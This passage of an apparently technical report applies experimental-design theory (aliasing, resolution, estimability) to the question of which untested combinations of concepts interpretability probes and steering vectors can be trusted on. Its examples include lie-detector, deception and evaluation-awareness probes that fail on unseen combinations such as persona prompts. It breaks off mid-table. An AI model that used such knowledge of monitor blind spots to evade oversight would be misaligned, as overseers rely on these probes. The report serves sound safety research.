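# Which untested combinations of concepts an interpretability finding can be trusted to cover

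## Probes, steering vectors and the combinations they are tested on

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. Much recent work concerns large language models, and many results are claims such as "this direction in the model's internal state tracks deception" or "adding this vector makes the model flatter the user". Researchers establish such a result on a limited collection of texts, perhaps short English statements. Other people then rely on it for texts that differ in several ways at once, such as a Spanish conversation in which the model plays a character. Researchers may have tested Spanish and role-play separately, but nobody has tested them together. Statisticians who plan experiments have long worked on the same problem, because they can rarely test every combination of conditions either. Their central concept is aliasing,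 which occurs when test results fit two explanations equally well.

### Activations and the tools that use them

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, the model computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. In Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta, each list has 4,096 entries, so it is a point in a 4,096-dimensional space. Much of interpretability relies on the observation that many concepts correspond to directions in that space.

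A linear probe is a simple classifier that turns a list of activations x into one number, s = w·x + b, by multiplying each activation by a weight and adding up the products and a constant. The function 1/(1 + e^(−s)) converts s into the probability that the concept is present, so s is the log-odds. To train the probe, a researcher collects labeled texts and adjusts w and b until the probabilities fit the labels, leaving the language model unchanged. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the activations of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to flag requests for help with cyberattacks, and their findings informed probes that Google runs in the public Gemini. These probes add very little computation because the model already produces the activations.

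A steering vector changes a model's behaviour, whereas a probe only measures its activations. The simplest way to build a steering vector is to take the average activation over texts that show a concept and subtract the average over texts that do not: v = mean(with) − mean(without). While the model writes, the researcher adds a multiple of v to its activations, so that h becomes h + αv. In Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025), researchers prompted two open models to give sycophantic and non-sycophantic answers and took the difference in activations. When they added this difference back, the models flattered their users. The same vector can also serve as a detector. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for such tools, multiplies a new activation by v and uses the result as a score.

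A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It is a small network with an encoder, which rewrites an activation as a longer list of features, and a decoder, which rebuilds the activation from that list. The list has to be longer because the model stores more concepts than the activation has dimensions, which is called superposition. Training penalises both errors in the rebuilt activation and the total amount of feature activity, so that only a few features are active on any one text. In *RAVEL*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained one that turns a 4,096-number activation from Llama 2 7B into 16,384 features. A researcher then names a feature based on the texts on which it is active. For example, one feature might be active mainly on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge.

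None of these tools guarantees what its scores measure. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) points out that probes pick up correlations, some of which will be spurious in a space with thousands of dimensions. It recommends checking a probe on data that varies in ways relevant to the task. That is sound advice, but it doesn't specify what to vary or in which combinations.

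### Three ways for a text to be new

Here, a concept is a property of a text or situation that can take two or more values. Language has values such as English and Spanish, and truth has the values true and false. A combination consists of one value for every concept on a list, such as "true, negated, Spanish". A finding's tested set is the set of combinations on which someone has checked it.

Suppose a probe for truth has passed its checks on affirmative and negated English statements and on affirmative Spanish ones. A text can then be new in three senses.

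- **New wording.** The text is another affirmative Spanish statement, with words the researcher did not use. Its combination is in the tested set.
- **A new combination of familiar values.** The text is a negated Spanish statement. The researcher has checked Spanish and has checked negation, but never in one sentence.
- **A new value.** The text is in Finnish, and the tested set contains no Finnish at all.

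Evaluations often measure the first and the last of these. Huang and colleagues built a separate split for each. One split held back a quarter of the prompt templates for the final test and kept the same cities, people and objects throughout. The other held back a quarter of the cities, people and objects and kept the templates. In *MAxBench*, Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues (2026) set a similar requirement for concepts with many values. A representation of "animals" built from some animals should also produce animals that were absent from the data.

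Of the three cases, only new combinations of familiar values allow the tester to draw on the structure of the tested set. Negation and Spanish, for example, have each been tested, though not together. If they act separately, the existing measurements determine the result for a negated Spanish sentence. Otherwise, the tester also needs to know how much they interfere with each other. Finnish has not been tested at all, so there is no measurement to start from.

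### Writing a finding down as a table

The table below lists the imaginary truth probe's tested set row by row. All the counts are invented.

| Language | Form | Truth | Example | Texts checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | affirmative | true | Paris is in France | 400 |
| English | affirmative | false | Paris is in Japan | 400 |
| English | negated | true | Paris is not in Japan | 150 |
| English | negated | false | Paris is not in France | 150 |
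| Spanish | affirmative | true | París está en Francia | 60 |
| Spanish | affirmative | false | París está en Japón | 60 |
| Spanish | negated | true | París no está en Japón | 0 |
| Spanish | negated | false | París no está en Francia | 0 |

Truth is the concept of interest, while language and negation merely vary. The record should also include the concepts that stay fixed. Here, every text is a bare statement rather than a chat, and no text involves role-play. If the researcher adds role-play to the list, the table grows to sixteen rows, and the eight new rows are all empty. Some papers report what they held fixed. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), a study of probes for different types of deception, notes among its limitations that all its experiments were in English.

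A combination counts as tested when somebody has measured the finding on it, whether or not the training data included it. Kramár and colleagues list nine kinds of data, such as multi-turn attacks and long harmless inputs, and mark whether they used each for training, validation or testing. They tested their probes on all nine but trained them on only five. The training data had no long inputs, and testing on long inputs exposed the weakness of the older probe designs.

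A large number in one row does not always make up for a zero in another. Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, trained probes on 10 to 590 generated conversations, sorted into kinds. A probe typically reached half of its possible improvement within about 7 to 11 conversations of the right kind. When Checkervarty removed the right kind and kept all the others, a probe that flags high-stakes situations still achieved 95% of the improvement, while a probe that judges whether a reply follows the user's instruction achieved about two thirds. These kinds differ in many respects at once, so they are not single rows of a table like the one above, but the results show that how much training on one row helps with another depends on the concept.

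Research on evaluation awareness, the supposed ability of a model to tell a test from ordinary use, provides an example with real measurements. Researchers trained probes to separate benchmark questions from everyday chat and took their high accuracy as evidence of this ability. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, noticed that the purpose of the prompt and its format varied together, and added the two missing combinations. The figures give the share of prompts that the probe, trained on 1,076 prompts from each of two combinations, classified as tests.

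| Format | Purpose: test | Purpose: ordinary use |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark layout | 98.8% (in training) | 94.5% |
| Free-form | 0.0% | 0.0% (in training) |

On the two training cells, the probe looks close to perfect. Across all four, its output depends mostly on the prompt's layout and hardly on its purpose. Devbunova also rewrote everyday prompts in a formal academic tone without changing their layout, and the probe still classified almost none of them as tests, so tone is not the explanation. The 94.5% is stronger evidence than the other new figure because those prompts are everyday requests in a new layout, whereas the free-form "tests" are opening lines from a dialogue benchmark, which Devbunova calls an approximation. A second probe, trained on all four cells, misclassified only 7.2% of the rewritten everyday prompts.

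Work on lying has the same gap. *Rift* (2026) reports a probe that perfectly separated lies from honest answers across geography, science and history, whichever of the three it was trained on. But every lie came from one role-play template, and every honest answer came from a short direct question. A table of every combination of deception, role-play and subject would have twelve rows, and the experiment fills six. Perfect transfer between subjects therefore doesn't show how the probe would classify an honest answer inside the role-play. *Rift* itself suggests that the probe may have learned the template.

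von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, filled a cell of exactly this sort. They began with true answers under an ordinary assistant prompt and false answers under a persona prompt ("You are a staunch flat-earther"), then placed the true answers under the persona prompt too. They scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true answer ranks above a randomly chosen false one, where 0.5 is guessing. On Llama 3.3 70B one probe fell from 0.901 to 0.328 and another from 0.862 to 0.438, while a third barely moved, from 0.906 to 0.901. In the original data nothing distinguished the third probe from the first. The new cell brings more than one change with it, since a true answer from a flat-earther is also an unlikely answer and a disobedient one, and the drop alone does not show which of these misled the probes. A false answer under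 the ordinary prompt would be the fourth cell, and neither version of the dataset contains it.

### The arithmetic of full testing

Testing every combination would settle which ones a finding covers. The number of combinations is the product of the numbers of values the concepts can take, so n two-valued concepts give 2ⁿ combinations. Three concepts give 8, ten give 1,024, and twenty give 1,048,576. Twenty is a reasonable number for a deployed monitor, once the list includes language, negation, role-play, format, length, tone, topic, number of turns and tool use. Several of these have far more than two values.

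Generating texts for every combination of concepts is cheap, but someone has to check that each text really has the values its row claims. Wu and colleagues put the cost of one synthetic example at under $0.00006. At that price, by this report's calculation, a hundred examples for each of the 1,024 combinations of ten two-valued concepts would cost about six dollars, and for twenty concepts about $6,300. Each added concept doubles the number of texts to generate and check. With twenty concepts there would be about 105 million texts, and a reader who spent ten seconds on each would need 33 years without a break. For comparison, von Klinski and colleagues had one author review by hand the material behind 8,916 responses. A language model could do the reading, but its judgements would need checking on the same combinations. Some combinations are also hard to write texts for. Devbunova could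 rewrite only some everyday requests as benchmark questions, because many make no sense in that form.

So every realistic tested set is a small part of its table, and what matters is which part.

### What common evaluations check

Most evaluations do not choose that part deliberately, because they look at one concept at a time. In AxBench, for example, Wu and colleagues gave each of 500 concepts 144 training examples and about 72 test examples, some with the concept and some without. For detection, the difference-in-means vector reached an average AUROC of 0.942, the linear probe 0.940 and the sparse autoencoder 0.695, or 0.917 when labelled data was used to pick the best feature. These figures show how well each tool detects a given concept, but not which combinations of concepts it can detect it in. Ten background concepts would produce 1,024 combinations, of which 72 texts can cover at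 most 72, and the benchmark does not track which ones.

Its construction also makes some concepts occur together. The examples that contain a concept start from instructions in a single genre (text, code or mathematics), whichever suits the concept, while the ordinary counterexamples come from all three, 70% of them from text. For a programming concept, the examples that contain it are therefore largely the same as the examples about code. Wu and colleagues make the test harder by adding texts that use a related word in a different sense, which catches a detector that responds only to the word. Even so, a classifier that only counts words scored 0.914.

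MAxBench, published in September 2026, extends the approach to concepts with many values, such as countries and days of the week. It compares ten methods on six concepts in four models. Its two criteria, each applied to one concept at a time, are whether a representation yields only the target concept and whether it yields all of it.

RAVEL (2024) also tests explicitly whether changing one concept affects others. It takes a prompt such as "Paris is in the continent of" and replaces the part of the activation that supposedly encodes the continent with the corresponding part from a sentence about Tokyo. The model should now answer "Asia", and the Cause score is the share of cases in which it does. RAVEL makes the same replacement while the model completes "People in Paris speak". The answer should remain "French", and the Iso score is the share of cases in which the other attributes stay the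 same. On unseen entities, the average of the two scores was 60.1% for the best method, which trains on both goals together, 48.6% for the sparse autoencoder, and 40.5% for swapping the whole activation.

The Iso score does check for interference between concepts, but each replacement targets one attribute, so the two scores do not determine what happens when someone changes continent and language together. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) observe that studies that detect or steer single concepts leave open whether those concepts are independent. They generated sentences from a grammar and labelled each for voice (two values), tense (two), sentiment (three) and subject area (four). That makes 48 combinations, and their test set of 1,007 sentences would contain about 21 for each if spread evenly.

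## Finding which explanations a test cannot tell apart

When a tested set covers only part of its table of combinations, some explanations of the result fit equally well, and a short calculation lists them. D. J. Finney introduced the idea in 1945 for experiments that run only a fraction of the possible combinations. Finney (1946), in *Recent developments in the design of field experiments*, explained that in such farm trials each effect has one or more "aliases", so an experimenter who sees a difference in yields cannot tell whether the effect or an alias produced it. Box and Hunter (1961), in *The 2k-p Fractional Factorial Designs Part I*, reduced the work to multiplying columns of plus and minus signs. Before that, Wu (2017) recalls in *A fresh look at effect aliasing and interactions*, constructing such experiments took finite geometry.

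None of these papers is about neural networks. The derivations below apply their algebra to probes, and the probe scores are invented unless the text names the study they come from.

### A score as a sum of effects

Code each two-valued concept as +1 or −1. For a truth probe, let A be +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and let P be +1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The product AP is then +1 when the two codes match and −1 when they differ. Any table of four scores fits the formula

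score = β₀ + β_A·A + β_P·P + β_AP·AP

exactly, because there are four scores and four coefficients. For n concepts the formula has one term for every subset S of them:

score = Σ_S β_S · (product of the codes of the concepts in S)

The empty subset gives the constant β₀, single concepts give main effects, and larger subsets give interactions. There are as many subsets as combinations, 2ⁿ of each, so the formula can fit any set of probe scores exactly. With a complete table, each coefficient is the average of the scores after each is multiplied by the matching product of codes.

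Suppose the probe gives +3 to true affirmative statements and −3 to false ones, but −1 to true negated statements and +1 to false negated ones. The contrast between true and false is 6 for affirmative statements and −2 for negated ones. The average contrast is 2, and β_A is half of that, 1, because A changes by two units, from −1 to +1. The interaction measures how much the contrast depends on whether the statement is affirmative or negated. Wu defines it as half the difference between the two contrasts, which is 4 here. Halving again for the coding gives β_AP = 2. Statisticians usually report the figures before they are halved for the coding, so their "effects" are twice the coefficients used here.

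### Concepts that move together, and concepts that never move

Each effect's column lists its product of codes for every tested combination. Two effects are aliased when their columns are identical or differ only in sign in every row. If both effects have the column c, with coefficients β and β′, together they add βc + β′c = (β + β′)c to the scores. We can therefore estimate the sum β + β′ from the scores, but not β and β′ separately. If the columns have opposite signs, we can estimate only the difference.

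The simplest case is a pair of concepts that always occur together, written A = B. In the two training cells of Devbunova's evaluation-awareness probe, for example, A is purpose and B is layout. The gap between the cells was 98.8 percentage points, so β_A + β_B is half of that, 49.4. Any division of the 49.4 fits those two cells, including one in which purpose accounts for all of it. Devbunova's two extra cells let us calculate the division, which is 48.3 points for layout and 1.1 for purpose.

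A concept that never changes causes a different alias. The constant β₀ has a column of +1s, called I. If every tested statement is affirmative, the column for P is also all +1s, so I = P. Multiplying both sides by A gives A = AP. In the truth example, a researcher who tests only affirmative statements measures β_A + β_AP = 1 + 2 = 3, and the truth probe appears strong. On negated statements the coefficient is 1 − 2 = −1, so the probe labels false statements as true. A probe with β_A = 3 and no interaction would give the same test results but would also work on negated statements. Real truth probes have had this problem with negation.

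If m concepts stay constant, every effect has 2^m − 1 aliases of this kind. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* used only English, so each of its results for a type of deception is aliased with that type's interaction with language. No tester can remove every such alias, because there is always another property that nobody varied. But the tester can list the constant properties that might change how the model represents A.

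### A probe that passes on half the table

Aliases are harder to notice when every concept varies and no two vary together. Take a probe for harmful requests, and let A be +1 for harmful requests, B be +1 for requests framed as fiction, and C be +1 for requests in a language other than English. Suppose the true scores are

score = 0.5A + 1.5BC

and the researcher tests the four combinations for which ABC = +1.

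| Request (A) | Framing (B) | Language (C) | ABC | Tested? | Score | Sign correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| harmful | fiction | non-English | +1 | yes | +2 | yes |
| harmful | plain | English | +1 | yes | +2 | yes |
| harmless | fiction | English | +1 | yes | −2 | yes |
| harmless | plain | non-English | +1 | yes | −2 | yes |
| harmful | fiction | English | −1 | no | −1 | no |
| harmful | plain | non-English | −1 | no | −1 | no |
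| harmless | fiction | non-English | −1 | no | +1 | no |
| harmless | plain | English | −1 | no | +1 | no |

The probe looks perfect on the tested half of the combinations, where it gives harmful requests an 88% probability of being harmful and harmless ones 12%. On the untested half it is wrong every time, giving harmful requests 27% and harmless ones 73%. One of the combinations it gets wrong is a harmless request in plain English, which may well be the most common kind of request it would receive.

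In every tested row, A equals the product BC, so the test measures only the sum β_A + β_BC, which is 2. A regression on A alone would return a coefficient of 2 and fit all four scores without error. The usual checks for a lopsided dataset miss this problem. Each concept takes each of its values twice, and each pair of concepts takes all four of its joint values once, so harm has zero correlation with either fiction or language.

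Any two coefficients that add up to 2 would give the same scores on the tested half. On the untested half, where A = −BC, the score is (β_A − β_BC)·A, which has the correct sign only if β_A is greater than 1. A researcher who tested that half instead would have measured 0.5 − 1.5 = −1 and concluded that the probe's labels were reversed. Box and Hunter show that testing both halves separates the two effects. Half the sum of the results, (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5, is β_A, and half the difference, (2 + 1)/2 = 1.5, is β_BC.

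### The defining relation

There is no need to compare columns by eye. Since ABC = +1 in every tested row, the columns satisfy

I = ABC

which statisticians call the defining relation. To find the alias of an effect, multiply both sides by it and strike out any letter that appears twice, because A·A is always +1. This gives A = BC, B = AC and C = AB. The three-way interaction ABC becomes part of the constant. Eight unknown coefficients have shrunk to four sums, one for each tested combination. Had the researcher tested the half with ABC = −1, the relation would be I = −ABC and the aliases would be A = −BC and so on.

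Smaller fractions have more than one product that stays constant. Wu gives an example with six factors, in which an experiment runs 16 of the 64 combinations. In letters, the experimenter sets E equal to AB and F equal to BCDE. Each choice makes one "word" constant, ABE and BCDEF. Their product must then be constant as well, and after striking out repeated letters it is ACDF. The full defining relation is

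I = ABE = BCDEF = ACDF

Multiplying by E gives E = AB = BCDF = ACDEF, so a measurement of E is really the sum of four coefficients.

A fraction built this way is called regular. If it contains 1/2^p of the table, the effects fall into groups of 2^p, and the scores give only one signed sum of the effects in each group. For the monitor with twenty two-valued concepts from the previous section, a regular tested set of 1,024 combinations would leave 1,024 effects in every group. Experimenters accept such designs because most of these effects are interactions of many concepts, which they expect to be small.

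### Resolution

Box and Hunter grade a design by how many concepts its aliased effects involve. In a design of resolution R, no effect of p concepts is aliased with any effect of fewer than R − p concepts. For a regular fraction, R is the length of the shortest word in the defining relation. They describe resolutions III, IV and V, and the same rule applies to the two simpler cases.

| Resolution | Example of a shortest word | What it means |
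|---|---|---|
| I | P | P never changes, so A = AP |
| II | AB | Two concepts always occur together, so A = B |
| III | ABC | Main effects are clear of each other but not of two-way interactions: A = BC |
| IV | ABCD | Main effects are clear of two-way interactions, but those are aliased with one another: AB = CD |
| V | ABCDE | Main effects and two-way interactions are clear of each other, but AB = CDE |

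By this standard, an English-only study has resolution I when language is on the list. The lies and role-play in *Rift* have resolution II, and so does the training data of Devbunova's first probe. All three are below the lowest resolution that Box and Hunter described.

A higher resolution helps only if simple effects matter more than complex ones, an assumption statisticians call effect hierarchy. Woods and Lewis (2015), in *Design of Experiments for Screening*, report substantial evidence for it from physical experiments. They are more doubtful about a related assumption, strong heredity, under which an interaction is important only if every concept in it also has a large main effect. Some industrial experiments contradict strong heredity, and so does the harmful-request probe, where fiction and language have a large interaction but no main effects. Real probes would have to be tested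 to find out whether they behave like this, since industrial experiments do not settle the question.

Adding a fourth concept to that example shows the benefit of resolution IV. Let D be +1 for conversations with several turns, and suppose the researcher tests the eight combinations for which ABCD = +1. These include every combination of A, B and C, so the failures are now visible. The measured coefficient for harm is 0.5, which is correct unless there is a three-way interaction BCD. But BC is aliased with AD, so the researcher sees a single coefficient of 1.5 for both. The researcher cannot tell whether fiction and language combine to mislead the probe, or whether the probe reads harm correctly in long conversations and backwards in short ones. The two faults would need different repairs.

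Aliasing is a property of particular effects, so a dataset can be good enough for one claim and useless for another. Rosenbaum and Zubizarreta (2024) make this point about resolution IV designs in *Effect Aliasing in Observational Studies*. The data from such a design determine the main effects but cannot determine a model with all main effects and all two-way interactions.

### Irregular tested sets

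Real tested sets are seldom regular fractions. The truth probe in the previous section had six tested rows out of eight, with both kinds of negated Spanish statement missing. Two columns may then agree in some rows and not in others, which makes their effects partially aliased. Wu measures this with a correlation, calculated by multiplying the two columns row by row and averaging the products. The correlation is 0 for unaliased effects, ±1 for fully aliased effects, and in between for partially aliased ones. A two-level design in which only 0 and ±1 occur must be a regular fraction or repeated copies of one, so every other tested set has some partial aliasing. Resolution can still be defined for these sets. Beder and Diestelkamp (2015), in *Box-Hunter resolution in nonregular fractional factorial designs*, describe how several authors have extended the counting of word lengths to them.

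To calculate the aliases, split the effects into those the researcher fits and those the researcher leaves out. Put the columns of the fitted effects into a matrix X₁ and the others into X₂. The average scores are then y = X₁β₁ + X₂β₂. Least squares on the fitted effects alone gives (X₁ᵀX₁)⁻¹X₁ᵀy, and substituting for y shows that this estimates

β₁ + (X₁ᵀX₁)⁻¹X₁ᵀX₂ · β₂

The expression in front of β₂ is the alias matrix, which Woods and Lewis use to describe the bias from leaving effects out. Each entry shows how much of an omitted coefficient ends up in a fitted one. The tester can calculate the matrix before measuring anything.

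For the six tested rows, let T be truth, L be +1 for Spanish and N be +1 for negated statements. If the researcher fits only the constant and the three main effects, weighting every row equally, the alias matrix is as follows.

| Fitted effect | TL | TN | LN | TLN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| constant | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| T | −1/3 | −1/3 | 0 | −1/3 |
| L | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| N | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

The estimate for truth is β_T minus a third of each interaction that involves truth. If β_T is 1, β_TN is −0.9 and the other interactions are zero, the researcher estimates 1.3 and thinks the probe is better than it is. The coefficient for the interaction of language and negation is subtracted in full from the estimates for the constant, L and N, because LN equals −(1 + L + N) on the tested rows.

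Some entries also depend on how the rows are weighted. Most researchers fit the individual texts rather than averaging the rows first, so rows with more texts count for more. With the numbers of texts in that table, 400, 150 and 60 for each truth value, the three entries for T become −0.80 for TL, −0.51 for TN and +0.31 for TLN. This moves the estimate towards the probe's performance on affirmative English, where most of the texts are. The −1s in the LN column are the same under any weighting.

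Fitting TL and TN as well removes the partial aliases but leaves T fully aliased with −TLN. The estimate for truth now depends only on the negated English and affirmative Spanish rows, so the 800 affirmative English texts do not affect it. Pashley and Bind (2021), in *Causal Inference for Multiple Non-Randomized Treatments using Fractional Factorial Designs*, find a similar choice when one of eight combinations is missing. An analyst can use six rows, which aliases the estimate with several interactions at a weight of one third each, or four rows, which aliases it fully with the three-way interaction. The four-row version requires only the three-way interaction to be small, which is the safer assumption under effect hierarchy. They also warn that software makes such choices without reporting them. A regression program drops an interaction it cannot estimate, which amounts to setting it to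 zero, and the output does not show which estimates absorbed it.

Partial aliasing has misled experienced experimenters. Wu describes an experiment on the fatigue life of castings, with seven factors in twelve runs. The original analysis included only main effects and found two important ones, F and D, but D, a heat treatment, appeared to work in the wrong direction. D's column matches that of the interaction FG in eight of the twelve runs, a correlation of one third. A later analysis that allowed for interactions included F and FG and dropped D. F alone explained 45% of the variation, while F and FG together explained 90%.

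The reanalysis needed no new runs, and Wu argues that even full aliases can sometimes be separated without them. He replaces an interaction with "conditional main effects", such as the effect of A only where B is +1, and looks for a short list of them that explains the data. In a filtration experiment, this reduced five effects to three, one of which had a clear physical meaning, that the stirring rate mattered only at a low concentration of formaldehyde. But the method relies on an added assumption that few effects are active. That assumption gives the wrong answer for the harmful-request probe, because the shortest explanation of +2, +2, −2, −2 is that the probe detects only harm.

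### Text that nobody designed

An experimenter who tests only a fraction of the combinations chooses which effects are aliased. But much of the text used to check probes comes from logs, forums or existing benchmarks, where the aliases depend on how people happened to write and label the text. Rosenbaum and Zubizarreta study the same situation in social policy. In their simplest case, a government offers a benefit to eligible people from a certain date. Of the four groups (eligible or not, before or after the date), only eligible people after the date receive the benefit. Its effect is therefore aliased with the interaction of eligibility and time.

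Chat logs can have the same structure. Suppose a company updates its model, and the new version adds a warning to every answer about medicine and to no others. Let M be +1 for medical questions, U be +1 after the update, and W be +1 for answers with a warning, with each being −1 otherwise. Then W = (−1 + M + U + MU)/2. Once a researcher controls for topic (M) and date (U), W carries the same information as MU. A probe that seems to detect warnings may therefore be detecting some other change in how the updated model handles medical questions.

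If a test cannot tell two explanations apart, adjusting the data afterwards doesn't help. Rosenbaum and Zubizarreta examined an Austrian reform of August 1989, which raised unemployment benefits for people with low earnings and extended them for older workers who had seldom been unemployed. They matched 16,800 people in 4,200 sets of four. In 504 checks on characteristics and interactions that matching could balance, the groups being compared were more alike than random assignment would have made them. In another 252 checks, on interactions tied to the eligibility rules, many of the differences were severe, with a median P-value of 0.0000. They conclude that "covariates that are aliased cannot be controlled by any statistical method". However, each alias affected only some of the estimates. For example, a change over time that affected only low earners would bias the estimate for higher benefits,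 but it cancels out in their contrast for longer benefits.

Some combinations are missing because they are rare. Pashley and Bind use a national health survey to study how four common pesticides affect body mass index, and some combinations of exposures may have nobody in them. They treat such data as if they came from a fractional experiment and work out what its aliases would have been. They also caution against using a combination that has only one or two people, since the results then depend on whether those people are typical.

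The same procedure works for a collection of text. An analyst labels each text with its value for every concept on the list, notes which combinations occur, and writes out the columns for those combinations. If adding an effect's column does not raise the rank of the matrix, that column is a weighted sum of the others, and the data cannot determine its coefficient separately. Partial aliases appear in the alias matrix. The result depends on the list, so a concept that nobody labeled can still be aliased with the one under study. Generated text, such as AxBench's, needs the same check.

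### More texts from the same combinations

Adding texts to a tested set makes each average score more precise, but the columns keep the same entries, so every full alias remains. Rosenbaum and Zubizarreta note that an experimenter would rarely repeat a half fraction many times instead of running the whole table, whereas public policies often produce very large datasets with this structure. A large text collection can easily have this structure too. *The precision of fractional factorial designs under randomization* (Chen, 2026) proves that, for regular fractions in general, the estimate centres on the signed sum of the aliased effects, however many units each combination has.

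Suppose that individual scores from the harmful-request probe vary around their averages with a standard deviation of 2. With 100 texts for each of the four tested combinations, the 95% interval for the coefficient of harm is about 2.0 ± 0.2. With 10,000 texts for each, it is 2.0 ± 0.02. The true value is 0.5, so the extra 39,600 texts only narrow the interval around the wrong value. A held-out test set from the same four combinations would not reveal the error. Adding training examples from those combinations also cannot distinguish between two probes that give identical scores on them, because the probes' losses are identical.

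Concentrating the texts on fewer combinations does not make the estimate more precise. Chen finds that when the total number of units is fixed, having more units in each combination does not by itself reduce the variance. If the researcher had spread the same 400 texts over all eight combinations, 50 to each, the interval would have been just as narrow, at 0.5 ± 0.2. The only benefit of testing half the table is not having to write and check the other four kinds of text.

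## Deciding which untested combinations a result covers

Someone who relies on a probe usually wants to know its score on a particular untested combination, rather than the separate effect of each concept. The tests can determine that score even when the effects behind it are aliased. In *Rift*, the tested rows cannot separate lying from role-play. But if *Rift* had left out the honest answers about science, the other rows would still determine the missing score, provided the concepts' effects add up, because lying and role-play change together there as they do in the rest of the data.

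The criterion for such cases comes from the theory of linear models and recent work on classifiers. Applying it to probes and steering vectors is new, as are the error formulas below. The scores are again invented, except those attributed to a named study.

### The criterion

The first step is to choose a statistical model, meaning a list of the effects that may differ from zero. The additive model lists only the constant and the main effects. Each combination has a row of numbers, one for each listed effect. With three two-valued concepts, the additive model gives the combination (+, +, −) the row (1, 1, 1, −1), where the first entry belongs to the constant. The combination's score is the sum of these entries, each multiplied by its coefficient.

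An untested combination is covered exactly when its row r is a linear combination of the tested rows:

r = a₁r₁ + a₂r₂ + … + a_k·r_k

The untested score is then the sum of the tested scores weighted by a₁ to a_k, because every score uses the same coefficients. If no such weights exist, some change to the coefficients changes the untested score but none of the tested ones. Scaling that change can give the untested score any value while the tested scores stay the same.

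Statisticians call a quantity of this kind estimable. *Projection matrices and the sweep operator* (2024) defines a quantity as estimable if it stays the same under every change of coefficients that can't be detected in the data. *Top-k Retrieval Leaves Memory Value Undetermined* (2026) adds that every least-squares fit gives the same value for an estimable quantity. If a quantity isn't estimable, its value depends on which fit the software returns.

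The criterion does not use the scores, so a tester can apply it before measuring anything. It also does not depend on how many texts each tested combination has. *Deconstructing Type III* (2017) proves this second point for a standard analysis of tables with empty cells, where what can be estimated depends on which cells are empty and not on how many observations the others contain.

Coverage depends on the chosen list of effects. If the list includes every interaction, each combination has its own free coefficient and no untested combination is covered. In *Learning Joint Interventional Effects from Single-Variable Interventions in Additive Models*, Kekić, Garrido Mejia and Schölkopf (2025) describe two systems, each with two switches and one outcome, that behave identically when left alone and when an experimenter sets either switch by itself. When the experimenter turns the first switch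 off and the second on, the outcome never happens in one system and happens with probability p² in the other, where p is the chance of each background cause. They then prove that experiments on single switches determine the joint result if the outcome is a sum of separate terms, one for each switch and its hidden cause.

### Filling in a missing cell

For the additive model, *Compositional Risk Minimization* (Mahajan, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2025) calls the set of covered combinations the discrete affine hull of the tested ones. "Affine" means that the weights add up to 1, which the constant's column guarantees. The definition gives each value of a concept its own column of zeros and ones, so it also works for concepts with more than two values.

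Their example uses photographs of waterbirds and landbirds against water or land, with no waterbirds on land in the training data. The row for this missing combination equals the row for landbirds on land, minus the row for landbirds on water, plus the row for waterbirds on water, so the weights are +1, −1 and +1. For a score, this means taking the score for a landbird on land and adding the change in score from landbird to waterbird on water.

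The truth probe's missing cells work the same way. In the previous section, true English statements scored +3 when affirmative and −1 when negated. If true affirmative Spanish statements score +2, the predicted score for true negated Spanish statements is 2 + (−1) − 3 = −2, so the probe would classify them as false. A combination is covered if the tester can work out its score, even if the probe misclassifies it.

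The half fraction from the previous section, with ABC = +1, needs all four of its tested scores to predict a fifth:

score(+,+,−) = ½·score(+,+,+) + ½·score(+,−,−) + ½·score(−,+,−) − ½·score(−,−,+)

Adding up each column confirms the weights. The constant gives ½ + ½ + ½ − ½ = 1, A gives ½ + ½ − ½ + ½ = 1, B gives ½ − ½ + ½ + ½ = 1, and C gives ½ − ½ − ½ − ½ = −1. Similar weights exist for the other three untested combinations, so under the additive model the tested half covers the whole table.

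### Which cells lie outside the hull

With two concepts, a tester can find the hull using a grid whose rows are the values of one concept and whose columns are the values of the other. The tester links any two tested cells that share a row or a column, and cells joined by a chain of links form a group. Mahajan and colleagues prove that a cell is in the hull exactly when its row and its column both occur in the same group. Statisticians call the design connected if there is only one group. *Empirical Bayes Estimates for a 2-Way Cross-Classified Additive Model* (2016) relies on connectedness to estimate the averages of empty cells.

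Devbunova's first probe was trained on two cells that share neither a layout nor a purpose. The cells therefore form two separate groups, and the result doesn't cover the other two cells even if layout and purpose are perfectly additive. The original lie-detector data of von Klinski and colleagues had the same problem until they added true answers under the persona prompt, which linked the two original cells. If the concepts are additive, the average score for the missing cell, false answers under an ordinary prompt, can be calculated from the average scores of the other three. The AUROC figures in the paper can't substitute for those averages.

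Nothing outside the hull can be recovered from the tested scores. Adding 5 to the term for each row in one group and subtracting 5 from the term for each of its columns leaves every score inside the group the same. No tested score changes, but a cell that takes its row from this group and its column from another goes up by 5. Mahajan and colleagues prove a corresponding theorem for their classifiers and write out the case of two concepts. They show that some models fit every training combination perfectly but are wrong on a combination outside the hull.

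### The error when concepts interact

Suppose the tester assumes additivity and is wrong. Call the error the prediction minus the true score. In a 2×2 table, the prediction for the cell (+, −) is

score(+,+) + score(−,−) − score(−,+)

The prediction gets the main effects right. The interaction AB is +1, +1 and −1 in these three cells, so it contributes 3β_AB to the prediction, but its true contribution at (+, −) is −β_AB. The error is therefore 4β_AB. If the predicted cell is (+, +) or (−, −), the error is −4β_AB.

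We can check the arithmetic with Devbunova's four measured cells. For free-form tests, the prediction from the other three cells is 98.8 + 0.0 − 94.5 = 4.3% flagged, and the measured figure was 0.0%. The 4.3-point difference is four times the interaction coefficient in that table, 1.075 points.

In the half fraction, each interaction takes the value of its alias in the prediction.

| Interaction | Alias | Value in the prediction | True value at (+,+,−) |
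|---|---|---|---|
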